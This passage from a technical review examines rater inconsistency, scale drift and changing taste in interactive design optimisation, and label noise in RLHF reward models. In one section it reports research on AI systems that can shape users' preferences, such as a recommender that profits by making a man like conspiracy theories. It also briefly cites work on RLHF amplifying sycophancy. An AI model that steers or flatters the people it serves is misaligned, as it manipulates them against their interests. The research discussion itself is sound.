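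The discounting rule doesn't remove random error. In the unfamiliar phase, it lowers scores by an amount that depends on their position, which creates a bias against whatever the program shows first. With an N_c of 5, a design that the rater scores at 0.8 gets 0.36 if it comes first and 0.72 if it comes fifth. In the fatigued phase, δ is random, so multiplying by 1 − δ adds an error of at least 18% of the score to the rater's own error. A more suitable correction would pull doubtful scores towards the average, as a Gaussian process does, or give them less weight.

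In the experiment, 40 students, half of them studying industrial design, evolved colour schemes for a handheld detector. They saw six designs on a screen and tried to find six satisfactory ones within 20 generations. With an ordinary interactive genetic algorithm, 27 of the 40 runs converged (67.5%), compared with 33 (82.5%) with the new method. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would still occur about one time in five. The average number of generations also fell from 18.2 to 15.8, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

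The design can't show that the noise model caused the improvement, because the ordinary algorithm lacked both the model and the fuzzy scores. The fuzzy scores may have contributed little. Raters chose one of seven phrases, and the program converted each phrase into four numbers, so "high" became 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The program then averaged these to 0.8 to calculate fitness, which makes the method an ordinary seven-level scale with slightly uneven steps.

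Yang and Tian's results for individual participants suggest that the noise model also did little. The unfamiliar phase ended after one design for 16 of the 40 participants and after nine at most, so it affected only the first two screens. The program detected fatigue in 38 participants, but for 34 of them it began on the last screen of the run. Scores from the screens in between, usually a dozen or more, went into the search unchanged. Something else, such as the seven-level scale or a different way of choosing parents, probably accounts for the two generations saved. To find out, the experimenters would need to test two more versions, one with only the noise model and one with only the fuzzy scores.

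### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

Preferential Bayesian optimisation includes the rater's error in the model instead of correcting scores before fitting. It places a Gaussian process over the unknown values f and assumes that a rater prefers A to B with probability Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ)) (*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, 2025). The same formula describes one noisy comparison on Onemax, but here it is used to estimate the values from the answers.

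The model can keep contradictory answers. If a rater picks A over B three times and B over A once, the values that best explain these answers alone put A 0.95σ above B. The model also assumes that candidates' values are not too far apart, which reduces this gap somewhat. If the rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, once each, the best explanation is that all three are about equal. Llorà's method would instead delete the oldest answer and produce a strict order from the other two.

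After each answer, the program updates its estimates and chooses the next question, balancing candidates that are likely to be good against those with uncertain estimates. One rule, the knowledge gradient, chooses the pair whose comparison should most improve the program's best recommendation after that one answer. Researchers had considered the exact calculation intractable for pairwise answers. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derived an exact formula that often outperformed existing rules on benchmark problems, though they also describe a case in which it works poorly.

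Other recent work deals with practical limits. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses the example of searching for the best avocado toast, where every new recipe has to be made and every comparison requires eating toast. Its method compares new candidates with existing ones and allows for raters who have no preference between two options. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) adapts local search methods to designs with many parameters, where learning about the whole design space would take too many comparisons.

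These methods usually assume that the rater's taste stays fixed and that reversed answers are noise. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) point out that people may change their goal during the search, and that methods that can handle noise need many more questions. Of the nine methods they review, only one models ties and none models a rater who hasn't formed a preference yet. After testing six interfaces with 360 people, they recommend having raters rank several options at once and show how far apart the options are.

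Preferential Bayesian optimisation suits an IEC session best when the design has few parameters and each judgment takes a lot of time or effort. A program can also combine the two approaches by fitting the same model to pairwise answers and using its predictions as fitness scores to breed a large population.

### Models trained on other people

A session of ten or twenty generations may end before a surrogate model has learned much about the rater. Training the model on someone else's judgments avoids this problem, but it only works if the two people judge similarly.

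In *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation through Fuzzy Systems* (2006), Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues tested this with designs for microscopic vibrating masses. Users could promote a design, demote it or leave it neutral. One researcher judged 927 designs, and the team used these judgments to train several machine-learning models and tune four hand-written rules. The rules demoted designs with very sharp angles, legs that were too stiff, or beams that were too short or too close together. The team tuned the learned models on another 347 designs scored in the same way, then tested them on data from nine sessions with six users.

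| Predictor | Accuracy on the 347 designs | Accuracy in user sessions | Clicks saved in user sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | 66.8% | 55.5% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 72.9% | 63.6% | 19% |
| Decision tree | 70.7% | 63.8% | 20% |
| Combined decision trees | 74.2% | 67.8% | 30% |
| Support vector machine | 74.7% | 65.5% | 24% |
| Four hand-written rules | – | 77% | 51% |

The learned models' accuracy fell by six to nine percentage points with new users, whose habits varied widely. One user never promoted a design, and another promoted 21% of them. The models still saved clicks, because leaving every design neutral would have matched these users' choices even less well.

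The comparison gives the hand-written rules an advantage. During the sessions, the rules' predicted score was preselected beside each design, and Kamalian and colleagues suspect that some users left it unchanged unless they strongly disagreed. The learned models had to predict scores that the rules may have influenced. Even so, the rules matched experienced designers 85% of the time and other users only 60%, which suggests that the rules captured a shared idea of good engineering.

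Preselected predictions can also distort later training, because a program that treats every prediction the user leaves unchanged as an independent judgment is trained on its own output. Sun and colleagues avoid much of this by retraining on scores the user has corrected and on fresh judgments of designs the model is unsure about.

*Interactive Evolutionary Computation with Evaluation Characteristics of Multi-IEC Users* (Henmi, Iwashita and Takagi, 2006) proposes keeping models of several earlier users. In each generation, the program compares the models' predictions with the current rater's scores and uses the closest model until it has learned a model of the current rater. In simulation, this sped up the search when the users were similar and could slow it down when they were not.

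Henmi and colleagues tested how similar real users are by having people score the same 15 designs on a five-level scale. Two people's scores typically differed by 1.1 levels for the micromachines, 1.5 for lighting in a computer-generated scene, and 1.8 to 1.9 for logos. Based on a comparison with the simulation, the researchers expect borrowed models to help with the first two tasks, especially early in the search. The score differences include each person's random error, so tastes may be somewhat closer than the figures suggest. Two people with identical tastes would still typically differ by 0.7 levels if each had an error of half a level.

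### When the search exploits the model's mistakes

A search on a surrogate model looks for the candidate with the highest prediction, which may be high only because the model is wrong. Suppose a rater scores posters at brightness levels 1 to 5 and gives them 2.2, 4.0, 5.4, 6.4 and 7.0 out of 10. These scores contain no errors, and the rater's liking peaks at level 6. A straight line fitted to the scores rises by 1.2 points per level, so a search on it picks the maximum brightness, level 10. The line predicts an impossible score of 13.4 there, while the rater would give a 4.

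Searching more candidates makes overestimates worse. If the model's errors are independent and have the same standard deviation as the true values, the highest prediction among 20 candidates averages 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, but that candidate's true value averages only 1.3 above it. With 10,000 candidates, these averages rise to 5.4 and 2.7. The larger search still finds a better candidate in this case, but errors are often larger in parts of the design space that the rater has never seen, and the true value can then fall while the prediction rises.

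New judgments limit the damage. If the program shows the rater the poster with a brightness of 10 and adds the score of 4 to its data, the slope of the line drops from 1.2 to 0.12. The model then predicts little gain from making posters brighter, and the large prediction error suggests that the model should be curved. Llorà's method collects such judgments in every round, because the model proposes half of the candidates in each new knockout.

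Besides the candidates with the highest predictions, the rater should see some that the model is uncertain about and some random ones, which can reveal good designs that the model underrates. Sun and colleagues rank candidates by the midpoint of the predicted range divided by its width, which favours reliable predictions. They add uncertain candidates when they retrain the model.

The program should also record each prediction before the rater answers, and compare the two before it retrains. If a rater has a flip rate of 18% and an error rate of 10%, even a perfect model of their taste would match only 90% of new answers to similar pairs. A surrogate that matches 98% of its training answers but 75% of new ones has learned some of the rater's errors, so the program needs a simpler model or more data. A surrogate that matches nearly 90% of new answers predicts about as well as the rater's consistency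 allows, but it may still share the rater's biases, because the new answers contain them too.

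## Handling a shifting scale and changing taste

A rater who marks an old poster lower than before may have become stricter or may have changed taste. If the rater has only become stricter, the marks fall but the order of the posters stays the same, and the program should rescale the marks. If the order has changed too, no rescaling can make the old and new marks agree, and someone has to decide whether the search should follow the new preference. Hidden repeats and anchor items, described earlier, help distinguish the two cases.

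Rescaling only helps programs that combine scores from different screens, such as those that train a surrogate on the whole session.

### The absolute scale

Wang and Takagi (2005), in *Improving the Performance of Predicting Users' Subjective Evaluation Characteristics*, put scores from different generations on what they call an absolute scale. The program carries a few candidates over to the next screen, where the rater scores them again. It then corrects every score on that screen:

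corrected score = new score − average of (new score − old score) for the carried-over candidates

Suppose three carried-over posters scored 5, 4 and 4 on the first screen and 3, 3 and 2 on the second. The changes are −2, −1 and −2, which average −1.67, so the program adds 1.67 to every score on the second screen. A new poster that scored 4 there ends up with 5.67. An adjusted score can reasonably exceed the top mark of 5, because a 5 on the first screen only meant that a poster was good compared with the others there.

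Wang and Takagi tested the method on two mathematical functions. A simulated rater sorted each generation of 20 candidates into five levels relative to one another, and a neural network trained on these scores predicted which new candidates to show. The search converged much faster when the network learned from corrected scores, especially in the first six generations. A follow-up, *Evaluation of User Fatigue Reduction Through IEC Rating-Scale Mapping* (Wang and Takagi, 2005), found this advantage on all seven of its test functions. In that study, the network chose the 20 most promising of 200 candidates for each screen.

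Wang and colleagues later tested the method with people searching 1,486 fashion images for clothes that looked light, heavy or energetic. Five women each used the new program and an ordinary one for five rounds per adjective, and six others judged which program had found more suitable images. One program won 71 of the 90 comparisons, lost 12 and tied 7. The definitions printed with the results identify the winner as the ordinary program, but Wang and colleagues conclude that the new one did better. The definitions are probably wrong, since four of the five users found the new program more satisfying and less tiring.

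Even so, the test provides little evidence about the absolute scale. The ordinary program had no neural network, so the other program's network could have produced the whole improvement even without correcting the scores. A fair test would have given both programs the network and corrected the scores in only one.

### How corrections go wrong

If each score has a random error of σ, a correction based on l carried-over candidates has a standard error of

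σ√(2/l)

With the error of 0.64 points from the beauty ratings, a shift measured from three carried-over candidates has an error of 0.52 points. Correcting a shift smaller than that will usually do more harm than good. In the beauty ratings, scores for the sunsets fell by about 0.2 points between passes, and a program would need at least 21 carried-over candidates to measure that shift with an error below 0.2 points.

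Wang and colleagues carried over three candidates because their simulated search did better with two to five than with six to ten. They attribute the difference to the loss of variety when many candidates reappear. Their simulated rater made no errors except rounding, so the test could not show the main drawback of using so few. The software function *build_equating_chain* links successive rounds of measurements and, according to its manual, issues a warning when fewer than five items connect two rounds.

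When a program repeats candidates to correct for shifts in the rater's scale, the choice of candidates matters as much as their number. Suppose it always carries over the three highest scorers out of 20. Their scores are high partly by luck, so they tend to fall the next time even if the scale has not moved. With a spread of one point in true values and an error of 0.64, the average fall is about half a point. The program would treat this fall as a sign that the rater had become stricter and add about half a point on every screen, or about 4.6 points after nine corrections. To avoid this, it should choose which candidates to repeat without using their scores.

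A stretched scale needs a different correction. If three posters scored 2, 3 and 4 at first and 1, 3 and 5 later, the average change is zero, but the gaps have doubled. The program can correct for this by matching the spread as well as the average:

corrected score = old average + (old spread / new spread) × (new score − new average)

Here a later score of 4 becomes 3 + ½ × (4 − 3), or 3.5. With only three posters, random error can easily distort the ratio of the spreads, so this correction needs more anchors than a simple shift does.

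### Chains of corrections and fixed anchors

Wang and Takagi's correction links one screen to the next. To compare the tenth screen with the first, the program has to add up nine corrections, and their errors add up too. If it carries over different candidates each time, the standard error after n corrections is

σ√(2n/l)

With three candidates per link and an error of 0.64, the standard error grows from 0.52 points after one correction to 1.57 after nine. If the same three candidates stay on every screen, it remains at 0.52, because the errors in their intermediate scores cancel and only their first and latest scores matter. Keeping six candidates on every screen reduces it to 0.37.

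Testing organisations face the same problem when they compare scores from different versions of an exam. Guo (2010), in *Accumulative Equating Error after a Chain of Linear Equatings*, warns that after many links the accumulated error may no longer be negligible compared with the test's own measurement error. *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift* examined data from 44 administrations of the SAT, the US college admission test, and found that conversions based on single links drifted further than those based on multiple links. Liu, Guo and Dorans (2014), in *A Comparison of Raw-to-Scale Conversion Consistency Between Single- and Multiple-Linking*, recommend using multiple links whenever possible. An IEC program could do this by linking each screen to both the previous one and the first.

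Fixed anchors work best when the rater's scale drifts slowly and the anchors stay within its range. They stop working once the candidates have improved so much that every anchor gets the lowest mark, because the rater cannot mark them any lower. The rater may also remember the anchors and repeat the old marks. In a long search, the program should therefore replace the anchors gradually, showing old and new ones together on at least one screen.

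Anchors should also vary in style. If they are all sombre and the rater comes to prefer cheerful posters, every anchor's score will fall. The program will then treat this as increased strictness and raise all the new scores, including those of posters the rater judged by the same standard as before.

A surrogate can estimate the shifts without relying on anchors alone. The program fits one set of weights for the posters' features and a separate constant for each screen. With 200 scores from ten screens, a model with five weights and ten constants has a typical prediction error of 0.27σ, compared with 0.17σ for a model with one constant and no shifts to estimate. Some carried-over posters are still useful because, without them, a screen's constant may absorb a real improvement that the features do not describe.

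### Forgetting old judgments

When taste changes, a rater's old judgments reflect what they used to want. The simplest remedy is a forgetting window, which keeps only the most recent judgments. Suppose a program estimates a rater's liking for cheerful posters by averaging their last n scores. Each score has a random error of 0.64, and the true liking rises by 0.02 points per judgment. The average then lags behind the true liking by 0.02 × (n − 1)/2 points.

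| Scores in the window | Random error | Lag | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 13 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A window of about 13 scores is best here. If taste changed half as fast, the best length would be about 20, and if it did not change at all, the program should keep every score. The rate of change is rarely known in advance, so the program has to choose the window by testing which length best predicts the rater's next scores.

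Discounting reduces the influence of old scores gradually. If each score counts 90% as much as the next newer one, the weighted average has the same random error and lag as a plain average of the latest 19 scores. *Time-Aware Latent Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026) lists resets and the removal of irrelevant data as other options, but builds time into the surrogate instead. In a Gaussian process, the correlation between two judgments then falls as the time between them grows. In the earlier example, a score two points above average raised the prediction for a similar candidate by 1.1 points. The same score would raise it by only 0.6 points if enough time had passed to halve the correlation. The method performed well in simulated molecular design with gradually changing preferences, but the paper notes that abrupt changes may need a different model.

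Wang and Takagi found that a search converged faster when its neural network learned from recent scores instead of all past ones. Dropping the old scores probably helped because they were on an outdated scale, since the benefit was smaller once the program had corrected the scores. It may also have helped by removing scores from parts of the design space that the search had already left. It cannot have helped the network follow a change in taste, because the simulated rater's target never changed.

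Forgetting old ratings can also make predictions worse. *Time effects in recommendations* (2009) describes Yehuda Koren's work on Netflix film ratings, where predictions improved as he gave less extra weight to recent data. According to Communications of the ACM, a four-star rating can mean "great" or "so-so" depending on a person's mood and the other films they have just seen, and their tastes may change separately. Koren modelled these changes, which let him keep using the old ratings.

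A change of taste often affects only some features. A rater who moves from sombre to cheerful colours may still want the same layout, and a window would throw away what the program knows about both. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, propose a model that forgets selectively. It keeps a measure of uncertainty, u, for each combination of features. When a prediction is further off than usual for that person, the model becomes less certain about the features involved. If only one feature is involved, the update is

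new u² = u² + η × error²

where η sets the speed of forgetting. With an uncertainty of 0.2, an error of 0.5 and an η of 1, the uncertainty rises to 0.54. Other features keep their old uncertainty, and no uncertainty can rise above its level before training. The program then tries more candidates with the features it is unsure about.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested the model on real ratings that 1,500 people gave to answers from 21 language models. To simulate a change of taste, they reversed some people's ratings after the initial training, so that the best answers became the worst. Selective forgetting scored 3 to 10 percentage points higher than sliding windows and discounting. When the ratings didn't change, selective forgetting did about as well as a program that always picked the answer with the highest predicted rating.

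The reversal was a harsh but unrealistic test of recovery, since it inverted everything the affected people liked. The method was designed for people who change only some of their preferences. It also learned from tens of thousands of interactions across many people, far more than one IEC session provides. The model increased its uncertainty after about 40% of interactions, so ordinary random error must often have triggered the increase too.

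### Optimisers that adapt to a changing decision maker

Interactive multi-objective optimisation has studied changing preferences more directly. A computer can calculate each objective, such as a bicycle's cost and weight, but a person has to decide how much extra cost a lighter frame is worth. The program learns this trade-off from the person's rankings of a few designs at a time. Campigotto and Passerini (2010), in *Adapting to a Realistic Decision Maker*, measured how inaccurate and contradictory answers affect one such program, BC-EMO. In his doctoral thesis, Campigotto (2010), *A Reactive Search Optimization approach to interactive decision making*, extended it to handle changes of preference:

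1. The program uses its current model to predict the person's newest rankings.
2. If accuracy has dropped by more than 10 percentage points, it assumes that the person's preferences have changed.
3. It multiplies the weight of all older answers by one minus the drop. For example, a drop from 90% to 65% leaves them with 75% of their weight. After a drop of 50 points or more, it discards them.
4. It restarts the search from a random population.

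Campigotto simulated a person whose preferences changed four times, gradually giving more weight to one of two objectives. The original program's final result was more than 35% worse than the best available. A version that learned only from the latest rankings was more than 30% worse than the best after the third change but recovered fully after the fourth. The extended version mostly stayed within 10% of the best when the simulated person ranked ten designs per round.

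The restart was probably important, because the original program's population had become stuck near the old favourites. A less drastic solution is to keep an archive of earlier candidates and bring back those that suit the new preference. *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* (Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues, 2024) mentions this method in its review.

A detector like Campigotto's can mistake random error for a change of taste. Suppose a rater with a 10% error rate compares five candidates in all ten possible pairs, and the program has a perfect model of the rater's taste. The model matches 90% of the answers on average, but fewer than 80% in about 7% of rounds. If the detector reports a change whenever the match falls below 80%, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten rounds is about 50%. The program should therefore ask a few more questions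 before it discards old answers.

Shavarani and colleagues compared three ways of handling old answers. Their simulated person ranked five designs in each of nine rounds and changed preferences once, in the third round. The program either kept all the answers, kept only the latest ranking, or deleted the old answers when it detected a change. It inferred a change when the latest ranking seemed to depend on an objective that the search was not using.

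Keeping only the latest ranking gave the worst final result however much the preference changed, even when it reversed completely. Five ranked designs are too few to learn from, especially on problems with up to 20 objectives. Deleting old answers after detecting a change gave the best final results, particularly when the change was large. Shavarani and colleagues suggest that keeping the old answers that still agree with the new preference could improve the method further.

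The program in *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) assigns probabilities to different sets of priorities and updates them as the situation changes, which avoids a sharp choice between keeping and deleting old judgments. An IEC program could likewise assign, say, an 80% chance that the rater still wants a sombre poster and a 20% chance that they now want a cheerful one, and show some of each.

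All of these experiments simulated the change in preference, so the researchers knew what the rater wanted at every moment. With a real rater, even if a detector identified every change perfectly, someone would still have to decide which preference the final design should satisfy.

### Which preference should count?

Preferential Bayesian optimisation usually treats a change of taste as noise. Wang and Takagi also describe old scores as noise when the target has moved, but their remedy is to use recent data, which favours the later taste. Campigotto takes nearly the opposite view, describing the search as a process in which both the program and the person learn, since people often learn what is possible only by seeing solutions. On this view, a program that suppresses changes of taste prevents the rater from benefiting from the search.

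Both views can be right about different changes. A passing preference for whatever resembles the last poster is noise, but a discovery that cheerful colours suit the event is not. Cases are harder when the change lasts but the rater might not welcome it on reflection. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines such cases for AI systems that can influence the preferences they are trying to satisfy. In its example, Alice asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food.

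One reason to serve the initial preference is that the person formed it before the program could influence them. A designer may also have agreed on a brief with a client, and the brief still applies if the designer comes to prefer something else during the session. But the initial preference may rest on ignorance of the alternatives, and always serving it would prevent the person from learning. Serving it doesn't always protect them from unwanted change either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one.

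The current preference belongs to the person who is judging, and following it respects their right to change their mind. But a program can change this preference to make it easier to satisfy. In another of Carroll's examples, a system loses 100 points the first time it shows a man conspiracy theories, because he dislikes them. Once he has come to like them, it gains 100 points each time it shows him more, so it comes out ahead from the third step. An IEC program that tried to maximise average scores over a long session could have a similar incentive to steer the rater towards designs that are easy for it to produce. Judging only by the final preference makes this worse, because it ignores the person's earlier objections.

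A considered preference is what the rater would want after seeing a fair range of designs and having time to think. This is the most attractive target in principle, but someone has to decide what counts as a fair range and enough thought. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets and find that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious.

One of the cautious targets accepts only actions that every version of the person would prefer to inaction. For posters, the final design would have to beat the starting design by both the rater's early and late standards. Suppose the starting poster rates 4 by both standards, a sombre one rates 6 early and 3 late, a cheerful one rates 2 early and 7 late, and a mixed one rates 5 by both. Only the mixed poster qualifies. Without it, the rule would keep the starting poster, even if the rater now strongly preferred the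 cheerful one for good reasons.

When someone is designing a poster for their own wall, the program can sensibly default to their current preference, provided they still hold it after a break. For a client's poster, the program should follow the brief until the client agrees to change it. If the task is to judge something other than personal taste, such as the clarity of a hearing aid, the program should not follow a change in preference.

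### Asking the rater

*Human-in-the-loop Handling of Knowledge Drift*, by Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, presents a method that detects a change automatically, asks the user what kind of change it was, and then adapts. The method is for systems such as personal assistants, which sort things into categories that may change. Asking helps because different kinds of change can look alike in the data, but the user often knows which one occurred.

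In an IEC session, the program could show an early favourite next to a current one and ask two questions: "Which do you prefer now?" and "Which is closer to what you set out to make?" Different answers suggest that the goal has changed. The program should leave out the posters' old scores, so that the rater does not simply try to be consistent. It can then ask what changed:

| Rater's answer | What the program should do |
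|---|---|
| "I'm marking more strictly" | Correct the scores and keep all the old judgments |
| "I want different colours but the same layout" | Reduce the weight of old evidence about colour only, and bring back varied colours |
| "I want something completely different" | Start a new search, and save the old favourites |
| "That was a mistake" | Correct that answer and leave the rest |
| "I like both" | Record a tie |

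Raters may not notice that they have become stricter, so the program should check the first answer against the anchor items. Raters can give the other answers more reliably, especially if they can look back at their earlier choices. *Dealing with Concept Drift in Exploratory Search* (Kangasrääsiö, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a timeline that shows users of a search system their past feedback, and a model that estimates which of it is still accurate. The model improved the search results, and the timeline made the system easier to use.

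Before finishing, the program can save the best design under the original brief and the best under the current preference, then ask the rater to compare them again the next day. A choice that the rater repeats the next day is better evidence of a considered preference than another comparison at the end of a long session. If the rater still cannot decide, the program can keep both designs.

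## How inconsistent preference labels affect reward models

An IEC program can prompt a rater to explain a changed judgment. Developers of language models can rarely do this, because they collect comparisons from many people before training. Each label records which of two answers to the same prompt one rater preferred, and the reward model learns from these labels to give every answer a score r.

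Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which is the formula from the travel surveys with α_t fixed at 1:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A gap of 2.20 between the scores means a 90% chance of preferring A. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, by minimising the total over all pairs of

loss = −log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

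Each label shifts the scores in proportion to one minus the probability the model assigned to the recorded choice. If the better answer already leads by 2.20, the model assigns it a probability of 0.9, so a correct label widens the lead with a weight of 0.1 and a reversed label narrows it with a weight of 0.9.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these scores then steer the language model's training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the usual goal as maximising

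average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model, and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. A simpler method, best-of-N, leaves the language model unchanged, draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model, and uses the change in an answer's log probability as its score. Label errors affect all three methods.

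Developers of reward models have far more labels than an IEC session produces, but they know less about each one. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, has 160,800 training pairs, while a long IEC session has about 200 judgments. The labels come from many people, so differences in taste are mixed up with mistakes, and a pair often gets only one label. The optimisation is also much stronger, because a reward model can score far more answers than anyone will check.

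### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how consistently people choose between two chatbot answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal facts about them and one without. Three days after the first comparisons, ten of the participants repeated 75 of them without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called the answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

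If all the other repeats were reversals, the flip rate was 32%, which the formula for hidden repeats converts to an error rate of 20%. The error rate would be 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones. But some people may have switched to "about the same", which the scale allowed, and others may really have changed their minds. Ten people are also too few for a precise figure. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for the agreement would run from 57% to 77%.

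Ratings show similar variation. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for near-identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. In 136 of 683 cases (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same exchange of greetings a 10, a 50 and a 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 16.7% of ratings for equivalent requests worded differently were more than 30 points apart. Some of these differences may come from people using the scale differently from one rating to the next, which would not have affected a choice between two answers shown side by side.

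In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half. The scale may explain part of this difference, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests, but the new verdicts are not necessarily more accurate, because removing raters also changes whose values the data represent.

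Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their choice is reversed. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices. On four trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had selected it. They didn't object to 91% of these swaps, and many praised the answer they had rejected. This suggests that written explanations are poor evidence that a label is right. The study doesn't measure how often people change their own choices, because nobody chose between the same two answers twice.

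### Changes over a session

Most studies that follow raters over time use simpler labels than preferences between chatbot answers. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled contrasting phrases in research papers, including whether they found them annoying. Each annotator saw 80 phrases again without being told they were repeats. One gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. The second annotator called 5.6% of the phrases from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so the increase looks more like a change of standard between days than fatigue.

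*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a gradual decline in the work of three people who labelled the sentiment of texts. Their average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 to 1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7 to 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. For two of the three, runs of five or more became more common in the same batches where agreement between annotators fell most steeply. The paper treats long runs as a sign of labelling without much attention.

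People's accuracy changes over time in very different ways. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people who sorted small photographs into ten classes, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One person was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then became much less accurate. Another improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers picked these people because their accuracy changed, so the examples don't show how common such changes are.

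Preference labels may drift for reasons that raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could change what raters reward, for example if the same people also review disturbing content. Pooling labels would not remove such a shared shift, but the shift itself is still a hypothesis to test. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and public preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier.

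### Cycles and disagreement between people

Recent counts of contradictory cycles come mainly from AI evaluators. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found that four language models contradicted themselves in 0.8% to 4.1% of cases overall, and the contradictions were concentrated in a few documents. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for Llama 3 8B, a small open model. These figures don't show how often people form cycles. Cycles also cannot appear in a dataset with only one pair per prompt.

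A low rate of cycles is also weaker evidence that judges are consistent when the list of answers is longer. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) shows that if *n* answers are evenly spaced in quality and judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, the expected number of cycles grows in proportion to *n*, while the largest possible number grows with *n*³, so the expected rate falls as the list gets longer. Most cycles involve answers that are close in rank.

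When developers pool preference labels, the majority preferences can form a cycle even if no rater makes a mistake. Suppose three raters rank three answers from best to worst, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no reward model can represent this cycle, because single scores always put the answers in order. Such cycles need not be common. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) found none in the majority preferences from a set of sushi rankings.

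Older figures on label quality mostly measure agreement between people. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI screened out most prospective raters for its 2022 language model InstructGPT who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. For the HH-RLHF dataset, Wu cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters. Participants in the swap experiment matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time.

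How often people agree with each other and how consistent each person is have to be measured separately. Two people with identical tastes and an error rate of 20% each would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of pairs. If that error rate applied to HH-RLHF, which is a guess, inconsistency within each person could explain most of the disagreement in its 63% agreement rate. But two perfectly consistent people with different tastes may agree no more often than that.

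Estimates of how many labels are wrong also call for caution. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects estimates of roughly 20% to 40%, including 19% to 37% for crowd workers, but these measure disagreement with a reference such as an expert. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model to identify suspect labels, which made up 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a dataset of summaries. Reversing them improved language models trained with DPO, so many were probably mistakes.

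### Random flips

Suppose that raters would prefer A to B with probability p if they made no slips, but that each label has a probability ε of coming out reversed. A appears as the winner if the rater prefers it and the label is right, or if the rater prefers B and the label is wrong:

observed p = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If p is 0.9 and ε is 0.2, A wins only 74% of the labels. The Bradley–Terry score gap is log(p / (1 − p)), so it shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. (Here ε is the error rate of a single label, not the flip rate on repeated questions.)

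| Labels flipped (ε) | Observed preference when p = 0.9 | Learned score gap | Labels needed for the same certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 × |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | at least 1.6 × |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | at least 2.8 × |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | at least 6.3 × |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | at least 25 × |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

If each label is flipped at random with probability ε below 0.5, A still wins more than half of the labels whenever p, its probability of winning without flips, is above 0.5. If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores follow the order of total wins, and random flips don't change that order. But flips reduce A's lead over an even split by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so the number of labels needed to detect it rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − 2ε)².

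A reward model doesn't need many labels for each pair because it learns features that many pairs share. Suppose raters prefer answers with a certain feature 60% of the time, but randomly flipped labels reduce this to 56% on average. With 10,000 pairs, the observed share will almost always be within one percentage point of 56%. With only 50 pairs, the labels will suggest the wrong preference about 20% of the time, compared with 8% without flips. Random error therefore most harms what the model learns about rare kinds of answer.

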